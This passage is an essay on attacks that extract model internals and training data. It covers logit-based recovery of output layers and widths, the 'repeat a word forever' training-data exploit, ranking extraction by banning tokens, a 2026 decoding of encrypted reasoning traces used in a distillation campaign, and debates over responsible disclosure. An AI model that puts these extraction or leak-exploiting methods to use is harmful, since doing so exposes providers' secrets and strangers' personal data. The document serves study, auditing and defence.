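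The decision to publish also depends on how much harm the attack could do. A one in ten chance of helping someone copy an output layer is acceptable because the harm would be small, but the same chance of helping someone copy the full weights of a model that can break into well-protected computer systems is not, even if the paper would teach defenders a great deal. In that case, at least until a fix is in place, researchers should give the details only to the developers who need them and tell the public at most that the problem exists.

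## Extraction as a way to check on model providers

Customers of a hosted model have to trust the provider about which model answers them. A smaller model, or a compressed copy of the advertised one, costs less to run, and its replies may look much the same. In March 2024, Finlayson and colleagues argued that customers can use the leak in the output layer to check which model they are getting. They prefer to see the leak as a feature that providers may choose to keep, because outside checks build trust and knowing a model's width does not help a competitor improve its own.

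### A model's image

The check and the attack both rely on the fact that a model's scores are always weighted sums of the columns of its output layer. Finlayson and colleagues call the set of all such sums the model's image. In every list of logits from the earlier four-token toy model, C's score is A's plus B's, and D's score is A's minus B's. The list 2, 5, 7, −3 satisfies both equations, so it belongs to the image. The list 2, 5, 6, −3 does not satisfy the first, so this model cannot have produced it.

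A real model's scores satisfy many more rules. LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, which leaves 27,904 independent rules. Another model's output would almost never satisfy them all by chance. The auditor does not need the exact weights, because a copy of the layer recovered only up to symmetry gives the same rules. The auditor also does not need to know which prompt produced the scores.

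Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of research models whose makers published copies saved at many points during training. They took one list of scores from a model with 70 million weights after 120,000 training steps. For each saved copy, they tried to write the list as a weighted sum of that copy's outputs. This worked only for the copy that had produced the list. It failed for the copies saved just before and after it, and for similar models.

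An auditor could use this to catch a company that sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, even if a hidden prompt tells the model to give a false name. A match is strong evidence that the company is using a particular model. A mismatch is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because the company could have changed the model's image by training it a little further.

### What a change in the scores means

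If a provider keeps its weights secret, a customer can still compare the model with its own past. Finlayson and colleagues suggest how to interpret the results:

| Scores for the same prompt | Image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | A new hidden prompt, or an update to only part of the model |
| Different | Slightly different, in a restricted way | A LoRA update |
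| Different | Different | Further training of the whole model |

If the scores change but the image does not, the provider has probably left the output layer alone and changed something before it. LoRA is a form of further training that takes little compute and adds a low-rank matrix to some of a model's weight matrices. Finlayson and colleagues had no efficient way to detect such an update. Developers can also apply LoRA only to earlier layers, which would look like a new hidden prompt.

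The first row of the table is also harder to apply than it looks, because OpenAI's API returned slightly different scores for identical requests. A customer has to distinguish an update from this ordinary variation.

### The estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues also used their method to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, then one of OpenAI's most popular models. Between February 1 and 19, 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 complete lists of next-token probabilities from version 0125. The singular values, which show how many independent patterns the lists contain, dropped sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. This suggests a width of at most about 4,650.

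They nevertheless concluded that the width was probably 4,096 (2¹²), because developers traditionally choose powers of two. Errors in the researchers' code or in OpenAI's could have corrupted some of the lists, and each corrupted list could add a spurious dimension. For example, 504 corrupted lists would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600.

The upper limit is much more trustworthy than the final estimate. The estimate requires errors in 8% to 9% of the lists, and Finlayson and colleagues did not identify any. That many errors are possible, since the API's varying scores made it easy to combine pieces of different lists by mistake. But the assumption that the width is a power of two is weak, because several OpenAI models have other widths, such as babbage-002's 1,536. A width of 4,608 (36 × 128) would fit the measurement without any errors.

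In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues used 4,650 as the model's width in a cost estimate and called it an upper limit. Carlini and colleagues had confirmed the widths of two other versions of the model but withheld them.

The 2024 paper then inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about 7 billion weights for each token, because most known models with a width of 4,096 are about that size. That width is itself a guess, and the total could be much larger if the model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token.

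### Signatures that are harder to forge

Anyone who extracts a model's image, the set of scores it can output, can also forge its outputs by inventing scores that fall within that set. This matters if a user and a provider disagree about whether the model produced a harmful reply.

In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues proposed using the ellipsoid on which a model's logits lie as a signature instead. A forger would have to fit the ellipsoid, at the prohibitive cost described earlier, but someone who knows it can easily check whether a list of logits lies on it. The researchers took outputs from four open models and adjusted them to fit one another's images, as a forger might. The distance to the ellipsoid still identified the true source every time, by several orders of magnitude.

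They imagine a law that makes providers share their ellipsoids with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful reply and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the logprobs. They acknowledge a gap in this scheme, since a forger could collect genuine lists of logprobs and string them together to spell out a sentence the model never wrote.

The scheme also requires logprobs, which few providers offer. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, showed that the order of the tokens, from most to least likely, is enough to identify a model, because the output layer limits which orders the model can produce. For example, a random layer with seven tokens and a width of 3 could produce only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders. For a real model, the share is extremely small. After one more training step, which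 changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, a small Pythia model could no longer produce any of the 100 complete orders they tested.

They prove that finding a layer that fits a given set of orders is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This is weaker security than a good cipher provides, because typical cases could still be easy.

Providers take a risk if they reveal complete rankings of tokens by likelihood, because enough of these rankings reveal an approximate copy of the output layer. This weakens one proposed defence against the 2024 attack, which is to replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens. A customer could still work out the ranking by banning the most likely token, seeing which one replaces it, banning that one too, and so on.

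A provider can avoid most of the leak by revealing only the top-ranked tokens. For the small Pythia model, revealing between about 370 and 16,000 tokens would identify the model without exposing its layer. Finlayson and colleagues suggest revealing as many tokens as the model's width. That would make the width public, but this seems a minor disclosure if it lets customers verify the model. Commercial APIs that report alternative tokens usually stop at 20, which is far too few to identify the model.

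### Catching a swapped model

Customers sometimes get a different model from the one they paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. They found 187 research papers that had used a total of 17 of these services. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the resellers, each endpoint being one model sold by one service. Eleven failed a test that identifies models by their answers to chosen questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official API, but about 37% through the resellers.

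Extracting the image is rarely a practical way to catch such swaps. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) rejected it because no well-known provider returned complete logprobs. They also found that tests based on text alone were easy to defeat. Text classifiers could distinguish a model from a compressed copy of itself no better than by guessing, and a provider could recognise common test questions and send only those to the real model.

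Detecting a change in a model takes much less information than extraction. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and compared the average logprobs for the first token of the reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents.

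In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a method that needs only text, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned logprobs. They look for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts the first token varies, and even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie.

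They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had replaced one Mistral model with another. The method only works with a very low temperature and access to the first token the model writes, so it would not work as designed on GPT-6 Astra, which hides its reasoning and does not accept custom temperatures.

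Some changes are mistakes rather than deceptions. Chauvin and colleagues point to bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and at their worst affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A customer whose software stops working properly will want to know about the change, whatever caused it.

Monitoring can show that a model has changed, but not that it was the advertised model originally. To check this, *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, calculates how improbable each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for the provider's settings, and counts the replies that still look improbable. In simulated audits of 200 requests, with a substitute model answering 10% of them, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints less than 7% of the time.

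However, results varied widely when the substitute was an earlier version of the same model. In one case, the method never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so customers cannot use it to check a closed model.

### Secrets that customers have paid to know

These cases support the general claim that a secret deserves less protection when it hides something customers paid for or regulators need. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) similarly says that customers should have assurance that AI companies can deliver what they promise.

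The claim is clearly right about a provider that advertises one model and serves another, because nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding a broken promise. It is much less persuasive when an honest provider wants to keep its model's width secret. Customers pay for a particular model, not for knowledge of its dimensions. An auditor learns the width only as a by-product of checking something else, and can announce that a provider has swapped its model without publishing the width or the extracted layer.

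Other customers could use a published width as a baseline to notice if the provider later switched to a narrower model, but logprob tracking can detect such a switch without revealing the width. Transparency is therefore a better reason to publish methods and run checks than to publish the estimate of 4,096, from which customers could learn little about whether they were getting the model they had paid for.

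Regulators need extraction less where they can demand such details directly, as the EU's AI Office can. They might still want an independent way to check the answers providers give.

### Audits behind closed doors

A developer could reply that confidential audits would achieve the same end without publishing anything. Cai and colleagues favour an existing technology for this, trusted execution environments, which are secure areas of a processor that can prove which program and weights are running without revealing the weights. In their test with a small model, using these environments reduced total output by less than 3% when the system was busy.

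Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose instead that an auditor get access to each model in advance. The auditor trains a small add-on that makes the model favour a secret set of words when it summarises its reasoning for the user. The auditor can later use the summary's text and a secret key to check which model wrote it, without further access to the provider's systems. This verifies only the summary, so a provider could still use another model for the answer itself.

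Both approaches need the provider's cooperation, and a provider that secretly swaps models is the least likely to give it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that outsiders' access to leading systems "remains dependent on developer discretion". *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that companies are becoming more restrictive about their data and architectures, which makes methods that work from the outside more desirable. Contacting a provider can also change how its service behaves, which is why the researchers who audited the unofficial resellers did not contact them during the study.

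This is a good objection to voluntary audits, but it applies to extraction too. A provider can withdraw logprobs, as OpenAI has for its newest models, and the customer then loses the image, the ellipsoid and logprob tracking. Tests that use only text are harder to block, because text is what the provider sells. A law could compel providers to accept confidential audits. Without such a law, customers who distrust a provider have to rely on what they can learn through the ordinary interface.

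## What researchers owe the developers they test

A team planning to publish an extraction attack has to decide whether to warn the developer first, how much to take from the model and what to leave out of the paper. Security researchers have argued about the warning for decades and distinguish three policies. Under non-disclosure, the finder never makes the flaw public. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, so users and attackers learn of the flaw at the same time. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the company privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay.

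Many people, including Carlini and colleagues, call the last policy "responsible disclosure". In *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, the coordination centre CERT/CC objects that "responsible" is too vague and draws attention to who is good or bad and away from the problem that needs fixing. The name also makes anyone who chooses a different policy sound irresponsible before they have given their reasons.

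### Where the 90 days come from

Coordinated disclosure does not specify who chooses the publication date. For more than a decade, Google's security researchers let the vendor choose. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, reported that during that period vendors took more than six months to fix many flaws and never fixed some (Google Project Zero, 2019).

Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a vendor releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days later, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise, it publishes on day 90. A vendor that commits to releasing a fix within the next 14 days may get an extension, in which case the team publishes the details by day 120 at the latest. If the vendor refuses to fix the flaw, the team makes its report public. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets only seven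 days.

Vendors nearly always meet the deadline. Of 1,927 flaws that Google Project Zero counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the extra two weeks. The team published the other 60 without a fix. These are Project Zero's own figures, and they may make the policy look slightly more effective than it is, because the team acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline.

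The 90-day disclosure deadline is a convention. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets 45 days, whether or not a patch exists, and Project Zero, which normally allows 90, allowed 216 for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. A sensible delay depends on how long the repair takes. Ninety days is generous for changing an API setting but may be far too short if a company has to retrain a model.

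Some people now think 90 days is too long even for ordinary software. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that security expert Himanshu Anand thinks the 90-day policy rests on outdated assumptions, including that the person who found a flaw is probably the only one who has. Jeremy Stanley wrote on a security mailing list in April 2026 that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such reports in secret. Alan Coopersmith (2026) replied that other maintainers facing similar floods of reports seemed to agree.

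Google Project Zero still uses its disclosure deadline. Its public list, *Reporting Transparency*, last updated on November 3, 2026, includes flaws that the team reported to Apple on October 30 with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

### Six decisions in the 2024 attack

Responsible disclosure involves several separate decisions: whether to ask permission, whom to notify, what to extract, what to withhold, what to delete and how long to wait. A team can handle some of these well and others badly, so praising its "responsible disclosure" as a whole can hide the bad decisions.

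Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's approval before they extracted anything from its models. They chose the five OpenAI models because they had advance permission for no others. As a result, the paper gives no width for any Google model, although it names Google's PaLM 2 as vulnerable to the attack and most of the team worked at Google DeepMind. Cooperation also had a scientific benefit, because only OpenAI could check the results against the true values.

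Before publishing "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model", the researchers told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several popular services that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. They also sent advance copies of the paper to everyone who might be affected, including companies whose exposure they could not confirm. Project Zero, by contrast, tells only the vendor or project responsible for the fix. By default it refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations, because sharing had led to a higher risk of leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include.

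It makes sense to report a flaw in a program to its maintainer alone, since one maintainer can usually repair it, and to report an API leak to every affected company, since each has to change its own API. But anyone who receives an advance copy of the attack could use it before the other companies have fixed their systems. That risk was acceptable for an attack that extracted only an output layer. A team with an attack on full weights should tell far fewer people, and tell most of them only which setting to switch off.

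The team also limited what it took. According to the results table, it extracted the output layers of only ada and babbage, and recovered only the width of the three newer models. Taking only what the claim requires is a good rule for any extraction study. Two layers from small, old models were enough to prove that the attack worked on a commercial service. Extracting a layer from gpt-3.5-turbo would have added little to that proof and taken something OpenAI valued more.

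After OpenAI helped confirm the results, the team deleted all the data associated with the attack. This prevents anyone from stealing the layers from the researchers' computers and removes the researchers' temptation to use them. It also prevents reanalysis, and outsiders have to take the team's word that it deleted everything and OpenAI's word that the numbers were right. Deletion was reasonable here because anyone can check the method on an open model. It would be a bad choice for a team that accused a provider of secretly swapping models, since the data would be the main evidence.

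"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" mentions no disclosure deadline. The team worked with the affected companies until they had defences in place, and then published. This went well because OpenAI and Google acted, but a team that always waits for a fix lets a slow company postpone publication indefinitely. Project Zero stopped letting vendors choose the date for this reason. Waiting is also risky when another team is close to finding the same attack. In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues were collecting outputs from OpenAI through the same combination of logprobs and logit bias.

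The last and most awkward decision was what to withhold. Carlini and colleagues published the widths of ada, babbage and babbage-002, explaining that the models were deprecated and that disclosure would do no harm. They withheld the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's request.

### The width that another team printed

In the same month, Finlayson and colleagues published their own estimate of at most about 4,650, and probably 4,096, for a third version of gpt-3.5-turbo. In the main text of their paper, they don't mention asking OpenAI's permission or warning it.

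Coordinated disclosure assumes that everyone wants the flaw fixed. Finlayson and colleagues, in "Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information", saw the leak as a useful feature. Researchers who want a company to leave an interface alone have little reason to report it for repair. Carlini and colleagues' private report led OpenAI to restrict the combination of settings that Finlayson's team had found useful.

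Withholding the number preserved some uncertainty. Someone who read both papers could guess that all three versions had a width of 4,096, but could not be sure that the guess was right or that the versions were the same. A figure confirmed by OpenAI would have removed that uncertainty for the versions it covered.

That uncertainty probably mattered very little. If a rival assumed a width of 4,096 and the true width was 4,608, which also fits the measurements, the rival would underestimate the size of each layer by about a fifth. But the rival also wouldn't know how many layers there were or whether the model used all its weights for every token, and these unknowns could change the estimate by much more.

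Withholding the number may have had a different benefit, because a company that sees researchers honour a small request has more reason to cooperate with the next team. That is a respectable reason to agree, as long as the request does not hide anything readers need to judge the attack. This request did not, because the paper still reported that the method had found both widths exactly.

A promise binds the people who make it, and Finlayson and colleagues had not promised OpenAI to keep the model's width secret, apart from whatever they accepted in its terms of use. But the reason for a promise can also apply to people who didn't make it. If publishing the width had put anyone in danger, Finlayson and colleagues would have had a duty to withhold it even if OpenAI had never spoken to another team. Since the likely harm was slight, the only remaining reason to withhold it was OpenAI's preference.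 They were in a position to know of that preference, because their paper discusses the one by Carlini and colleagues, which mentions OpenAI's request. A company's preference deserves some consideration, but not enough to outweigh the freedom to publish an independent measurement.

The estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width did not release Carlini and colleagues from their own agreement, because OpenAI had confirmed their figures but not the estimate. However, they published the widths of older models because those models were deprecated, and the same reason will apply to gpt-3.5-turbo once it is deprecated. An agreement to withhold a number should specify when it ends, since researchers may otherwise still be withholding the number when nobody can use the model.

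### Whether asking permission gives the company a veto

If researchers ask a company for permission to test an attack on its model and treat a refusal as final, the company can block the experiment but not publication of the method. If OpenAI had refused, Carlini and colleagues could still have published the mathematics and their tests on six open models, but they would have lost the results from OpenAI's models, which made the paper hard to ignore.

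If every research team needed a developer's permission, the companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to refuse. The published results would then come mostly from cooperative companies, and a careless reader might conclude that those companies had the worst security. Readers could already make this mistake with the 2024 paper, since all the commercial models in its results table are OpenAI's.

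Giving the developer notice and a publication deadline avoids most of the problem with requiring permission, because the developer gets time to act, and possibly to point out errors, but cannot prevent publication. It is reasonable to require permission as well when researchers want to take more than they need to demonstrate the leak, such as the whole output layer of a model that is still in use. Measuring a model's width with paid queries from one's own account reveals so little that permission should not be an ethical requirement, although a cautious researcher may want it for legal protection. Researchers checking whether a provider is secretly substituting a cheaper model can't begin by asking the provider.

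Asking permission is a poor test of researchers' conduct if only the well-connected can get it. Most of the 2024 team worked at Google DeepMind, but four members were at universities and one, Eric Wallace, was at OpenAI. Having a colleague inside OpenAI may have made it easier to get approval and confirm the results, though the paper doesn't say so. Finlayson and colleagues were all at the University of Southern California and had no coauthor at OpenAI.

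These affiliations also create conflicting interests. Google benefits if OpenAI looks careless, and someone at OpenAI might prefer a gentler paper. These interests matter more for what the paper leaves out than for the attack itself, which anyone can check. A reader can't tell whether the paper omits Google's own models because Google refused permission, because nobody asked, or for some other reason. Teams that rely on permission should list the companies they asked and the answers they got.

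### When the data belong to someone else

The weights in a model's output layer concern the developer and hardly anyone else. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers exposed strangers' personal details, so researchers' duties seem different in that case.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a few hundred repetitions, the model often drifted into other text, a small part of which was copied word for word from its training data. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages. They also checked 15,000 of the model's outputs for personal information such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays, and report that 16.9% contained memorised details of this kind.

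The paper and the team's web page, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, give an unusually full timeline:

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 11 | Milad Nasr notices ChatGPT's odd behaviour while working on another paper |
| July 31 | The team finds that long passages of the output match a public dataset |
| Early August | Other researchers discover the same trick, without realising that the output is training data |
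| August 30 | The team sends OpenAI a draft of its paper |
| November 28 | The team publishes, exactly 90 days later |

The team reported the flaw to OpenAI 30 days after its first match with the public dataset, which it describes as quick. Some of that time was surely necessary, because the researchers had to assemble nine terabytes of web data to identify copied text, and the full analysis took three weeks of computing on one large machine. But OpenAI did not need the full analysis to start investigating. When a flaw exposes personal data, a short warning on the first day is better than a finished draft a month later, especially if others have already noticed the trick.

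The paper prints the 100 longest passages, with sensitive details such as phone numbers and email addresses removed. Those passages include a lot of legal boilerplate and some programming code, so readers lose nothing by the removal. The team confirmed that text was memorised by finding it in public web data, so the personal details it confirmed were already online. Reprinting them in a widely read paper would still have made them easier to find.

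The duty to withhold personal data is stronger than the duty in the gpt-3.5-turbo case, and it does not depend on a request. OpenAI can agree to disclose a model's width, but it cannot consent on behalf of a person whose phone number is in the training data. A developer's permission to extract training data therefore resolves only the developer's own objections, and the researchers must still decide how much personal data they need to collect, who may see it and when to delete it.

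The case also shows how hard it is to notify the right people. Nasr and colleagues warned OpenAI and shared their findings with the makers of the open models they had studied. By the time 404 Media published *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, its reporters had tried the attack on ChatGPT and failed. But a reporter for The Decoder wrote that it still worked on a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Microsoft offered through its Azure cloud service, so some of Microsoft's customers apparently lacked the protection that OpenAI's customers had.

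Ordinary software has the same problem. Willis (2025), announcing a new Project Zero trial, points out that a flaw in a component is fixed for users only when they install the update, not when the component's maker sends a patch to the company that builds the product. In the trial, within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero announces the report and names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Companies that depend on the product then know a fix should be coming. AI researchers could do the same for a model that several companies host. They would have to word the notice carefully, because naming the API settings involved in the 2024 attack would have given much of it away.

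The 90 days did not produce a complete repair either. On its web page, the team distinguishes an exploit, a particular way of attacking a system, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. A filter stops the exploit by blocking requests to repeat a word forever, but the model has still memorised its training data. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, later described two attacks that undo a model's safety training and recover thousands of training examples.

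If researchers had to wait for a complete repair, they might never be able to publish. They should give the developer a fair chance to block the known attack, then publish and say clearly that the underlying weakness remains. Users who know about the weakness can at least keep private documents out of the data they use to train models.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

AI researchers borrowed the 90-day disclosure deadline from software security, but many AI companies lack the arrangements that make it work. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced a proposal by 34 researchers from fields including machine learning, law and security. It argues that researchers often do not know what to report, when or to whom, so many report nothing or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

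Under the proposal, researchers would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's replies, the report would also include statistics on how often the bad replies appear. Developers would set up a channel for these reports, accept anonymous ones and pay rewards for flaws beyond conventional security. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who needs it, including developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. It would also set the delay before publication and handle requests to extend it.

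In the two extraction cases, the center could have warned small companies that the 2024 team had never heard of and asked Microsoft whether its copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo had the fix. But Project Zero's experience is a warning that a report sent to dozens of organisations is more likely to leak. Longpre and Appel recognise that circulating a report before repairs are done is riskier when many systems share the flaw. The center would need different distribution lists for different dangers, and its collection of unrepaired flaws would make it an attractive target.

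Extraction attacks fit the standard report less well than harmful replies do. In the 2024 attack, no reply was bad and each logprob was correct. The leak appeared only when someone combined millions of logprobs, so measuring how often the model gave bad replies would be meaningless. The announcement also does not discuss what researchers should do with what they extract. A report on an extraction attack would also need to state what the team took, who has copies, when the team will delete them, and which numbers it has agreed to withhold and until when.

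Longpre and Appel also ask developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test their systems in good faith. They note that terms of use often forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which can deter people from looking for flaws. Under their proposal, a company would publish rules for testing and take legal action only if it had evidence that a researcher had broken them.

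Whether a safe harbour protects extraction research depends on its rules. A company could offer a generous one and still exclude the 2024 attack by banning large volumes of automated queries, as Microsoft's bounty terms for Copilot did. A safe harbour that covered only people who report flaws so that they can be fixed might leave out Finlayson and colleagues, who wanted customers to keep using the leak. A useful safe harbour would state how many queries a researcher may send, whether measuring a model's dimensions counts as reverse engineering, and whether it protects audits the company did not request.

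Company policies still had large gaps in 2025, when Longpre and Appel wrote that many companies offered only an email address for reports, and that bug bounties covering AI systems often accepted only security flaws. Governments have begun to encourage better policies. In July 2026, the American agencies CISA and NSA and partners in other countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, published the guide *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. A company that follows the usual model for such programmes will be ready to receive a report like the one OpenAI got, but it may not know how to respond to a researcher who wants to publish a measurement and isn't asking for a fix.

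Conferences can also apply some pressure, because researchers want their papers accepted. The 2024 paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning with an impact statement in which Carlini and colleagues describe whom they warned and why they published. Such a statement lets reviewers ask about a team's conduct, but only after the team has run its queries and extracted information. Reviewers can still insist that the team remove a phone number or a layer's weights from the paper, but it is too late to make the team warn a company before the experiment. A conference that wants researchers to get permission or give early notice therefore has to publish those expectations before they begin.

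## The hidden reasoning leak of 2026

Extracting an output layer harmed almost nobody, so publishing the attack was easy to justify. Publishing the 2026 leak of hidden reasoning was harder to justify, because the leak exposed strangers' passwords and somebody exploited it on a large scale before the companies fixed it.

A reasoning trace is a different kind of secret from a model's weights. Every customer uses the same weights, which stay fixed until the company updates them. Each query produces a new trace, which can repeat anything in the conversation and so may contain the user's secrets as well as the company's. Customers also hold encrypted copies of their own traces, but no copy of the weights.

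The weakness was that providers had not tied these encrypted traces to the conversations that produced them.

Thousands of reasoning traces are good training data for a rival, though a single trace is of little use. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment based on 10,000 prompts, in which a small model learned from a larger one. When the training data included a rough reconstruction of the larger model's reasoning as well as its answers, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 68.4% to 76.0%. Real traces would presumably raise the score further.

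### Two reports and a campaign

Matthew Green, a cryptographer, reported the weakness first. Panfilov and colleagues later showed that its consequences were much larger than he had found. In the meantime, other people were exploiting it against OpenAI, which described their activity in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Most of the campaign's dates and numbers below come from Johnson's CyberScoop article, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

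| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Green reports the weakness to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| May 29 | Green publishes his findings |
| July 1 | OpenAI sees the first signs of the campaign |
| Early July | Panfilov and colleagues run their tests |
| July 24–25 | The campaign reaches 16,000 requests from 4,000 users |
| July 28 | OpenAI stops the campaign, by then involving 15,000 users |
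| August | Outside researchers report a similar weakness to OpenAI |
| August 10 | Panfilov and colleagues publish |
| September 30 | OpenAI describes the campaign |

Green found the encrypted traces while setting up an AI agent, a program that lets a model carry out tasks on its own, and spent a weekend experimenting with them. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number on one account, and the number appeared in a conversation on another. But when he told a model not to reveal something, it usually complied, and he found no reliable way around this.

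OpenAI told Green that his report was unreproducible. He sent the company his scripts, but too late. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications, though it might add a warning to its developer documentation. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a post on his blog Cryptography Engineering, Green wrote that he "took those responses as permission" to publish. He urged both companies to fix the problem anyway, and said he was writing partly so that someone else could take the work further.

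Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and estimated that decoding 10,000 long traces would cost about $720. They could not compare the results with the true text, but on 120 programming problems, the lengths of the recovered traces usually came close to the providers' token counts.

The researchers then collected 6,708 logs of people's sessions with AI agents from GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites where people share code and data. The logs contained 315,320 encrypted traces, in which they found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords. Before publishing, they reported their findings to the model providers, to Hugging Face, and to Microsoft, which owns GitHub and hosts OpenAI's models. The providers acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working.

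### Who was behind the July campaign

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, but was unsure whether all the activity was related. Panfilov and colleagues were running their own tests in early July, so some of the first suspicious requests may have been theirs.

Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. The company told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply. On September 9, three weeks before OpenAI's report, China's Ministry of Commerce had rejected American accusations of distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

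Anthropic had been more forthcoming in February, when it also accused Moonshot. Outsiders knew what kind of evidence it had, though they could not check it. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers had made the same complaint about missing evidence in July, after American officials accused Moonshot.

The decoded traces provide a little independent evidence about Moonshot. When Panfilov and colleagues started Kimi K3's reasoning with a few words from a Claude trace, its visible answer became more like Claude's, and sometimes nearly identical. This may mean that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's output, though any model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given. A resemblance to Claude also cannot show who attacked OpenAI. OpenAI's accusation is plausible, given the earlier ones, but unproven.

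### Whether the May post helped the attackers

Green's post may have helped the people behind the July campaign. He told readers that the weakness existed and that he had not managed to exploit it fully, which is useful to anyone deciding what to work on. The first activity that OpenAI noticed came 33 days after the post. Panfilov and colleagues, who built on Green's work, had a working attack at about the same time, so a skilled team could evidently use the post to develop an attack in a few weeks.

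On the other reading, the providers were at fault because they did not act on a report they received in May. If OpenAI had tied each trace to its conversation in June, this attack would have failed, whatever its operators had read. The operators might also have found the weakness by themselves. In February, the Frontier Model Forum described attempts to obtain models' reasoning as among the most urgent forms of distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists reasoning extraction among the tactics of companies that had been copying American models since at least late 2024. This is much stronger evidence than there was for the output layer that people who would misuse a leak were already looking for one.

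Both readings could be true, since the campaign may have needed the post and the delay. OpenAI has some of the evidence that would help decide:

- **Activity before May 29.** If the same operators had already tried to exploit the weakness, the post did not give them the idea. OpenAI has reported only the earliest activity it observed, and it may not have searched older records for the same pattern.
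- **Similarities to Green's tests.** If the first attempts copied details of his examples, the operators had probably read the post. A completely different approach would suggest that they had not, though it would not prove it.
- **The handling of Green's report.** OpenAI could say what its staff tried, when they received his scripts and how long the eventual repair took. If the repair took two days, OpenAI could easily have made it in June. If it took two months, even a prompt start might have been too late.

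Messages between the operators would be better evidence than any of these, but OpenAI is unlikely to have them.

According to Johnson, OpenAI called the attackers' method "novel", which is hard to reconcile with the report it had received in May. The most charitable explanation is that Green had found the weakness but no reliable way to read the traces, and the attackers had found one.

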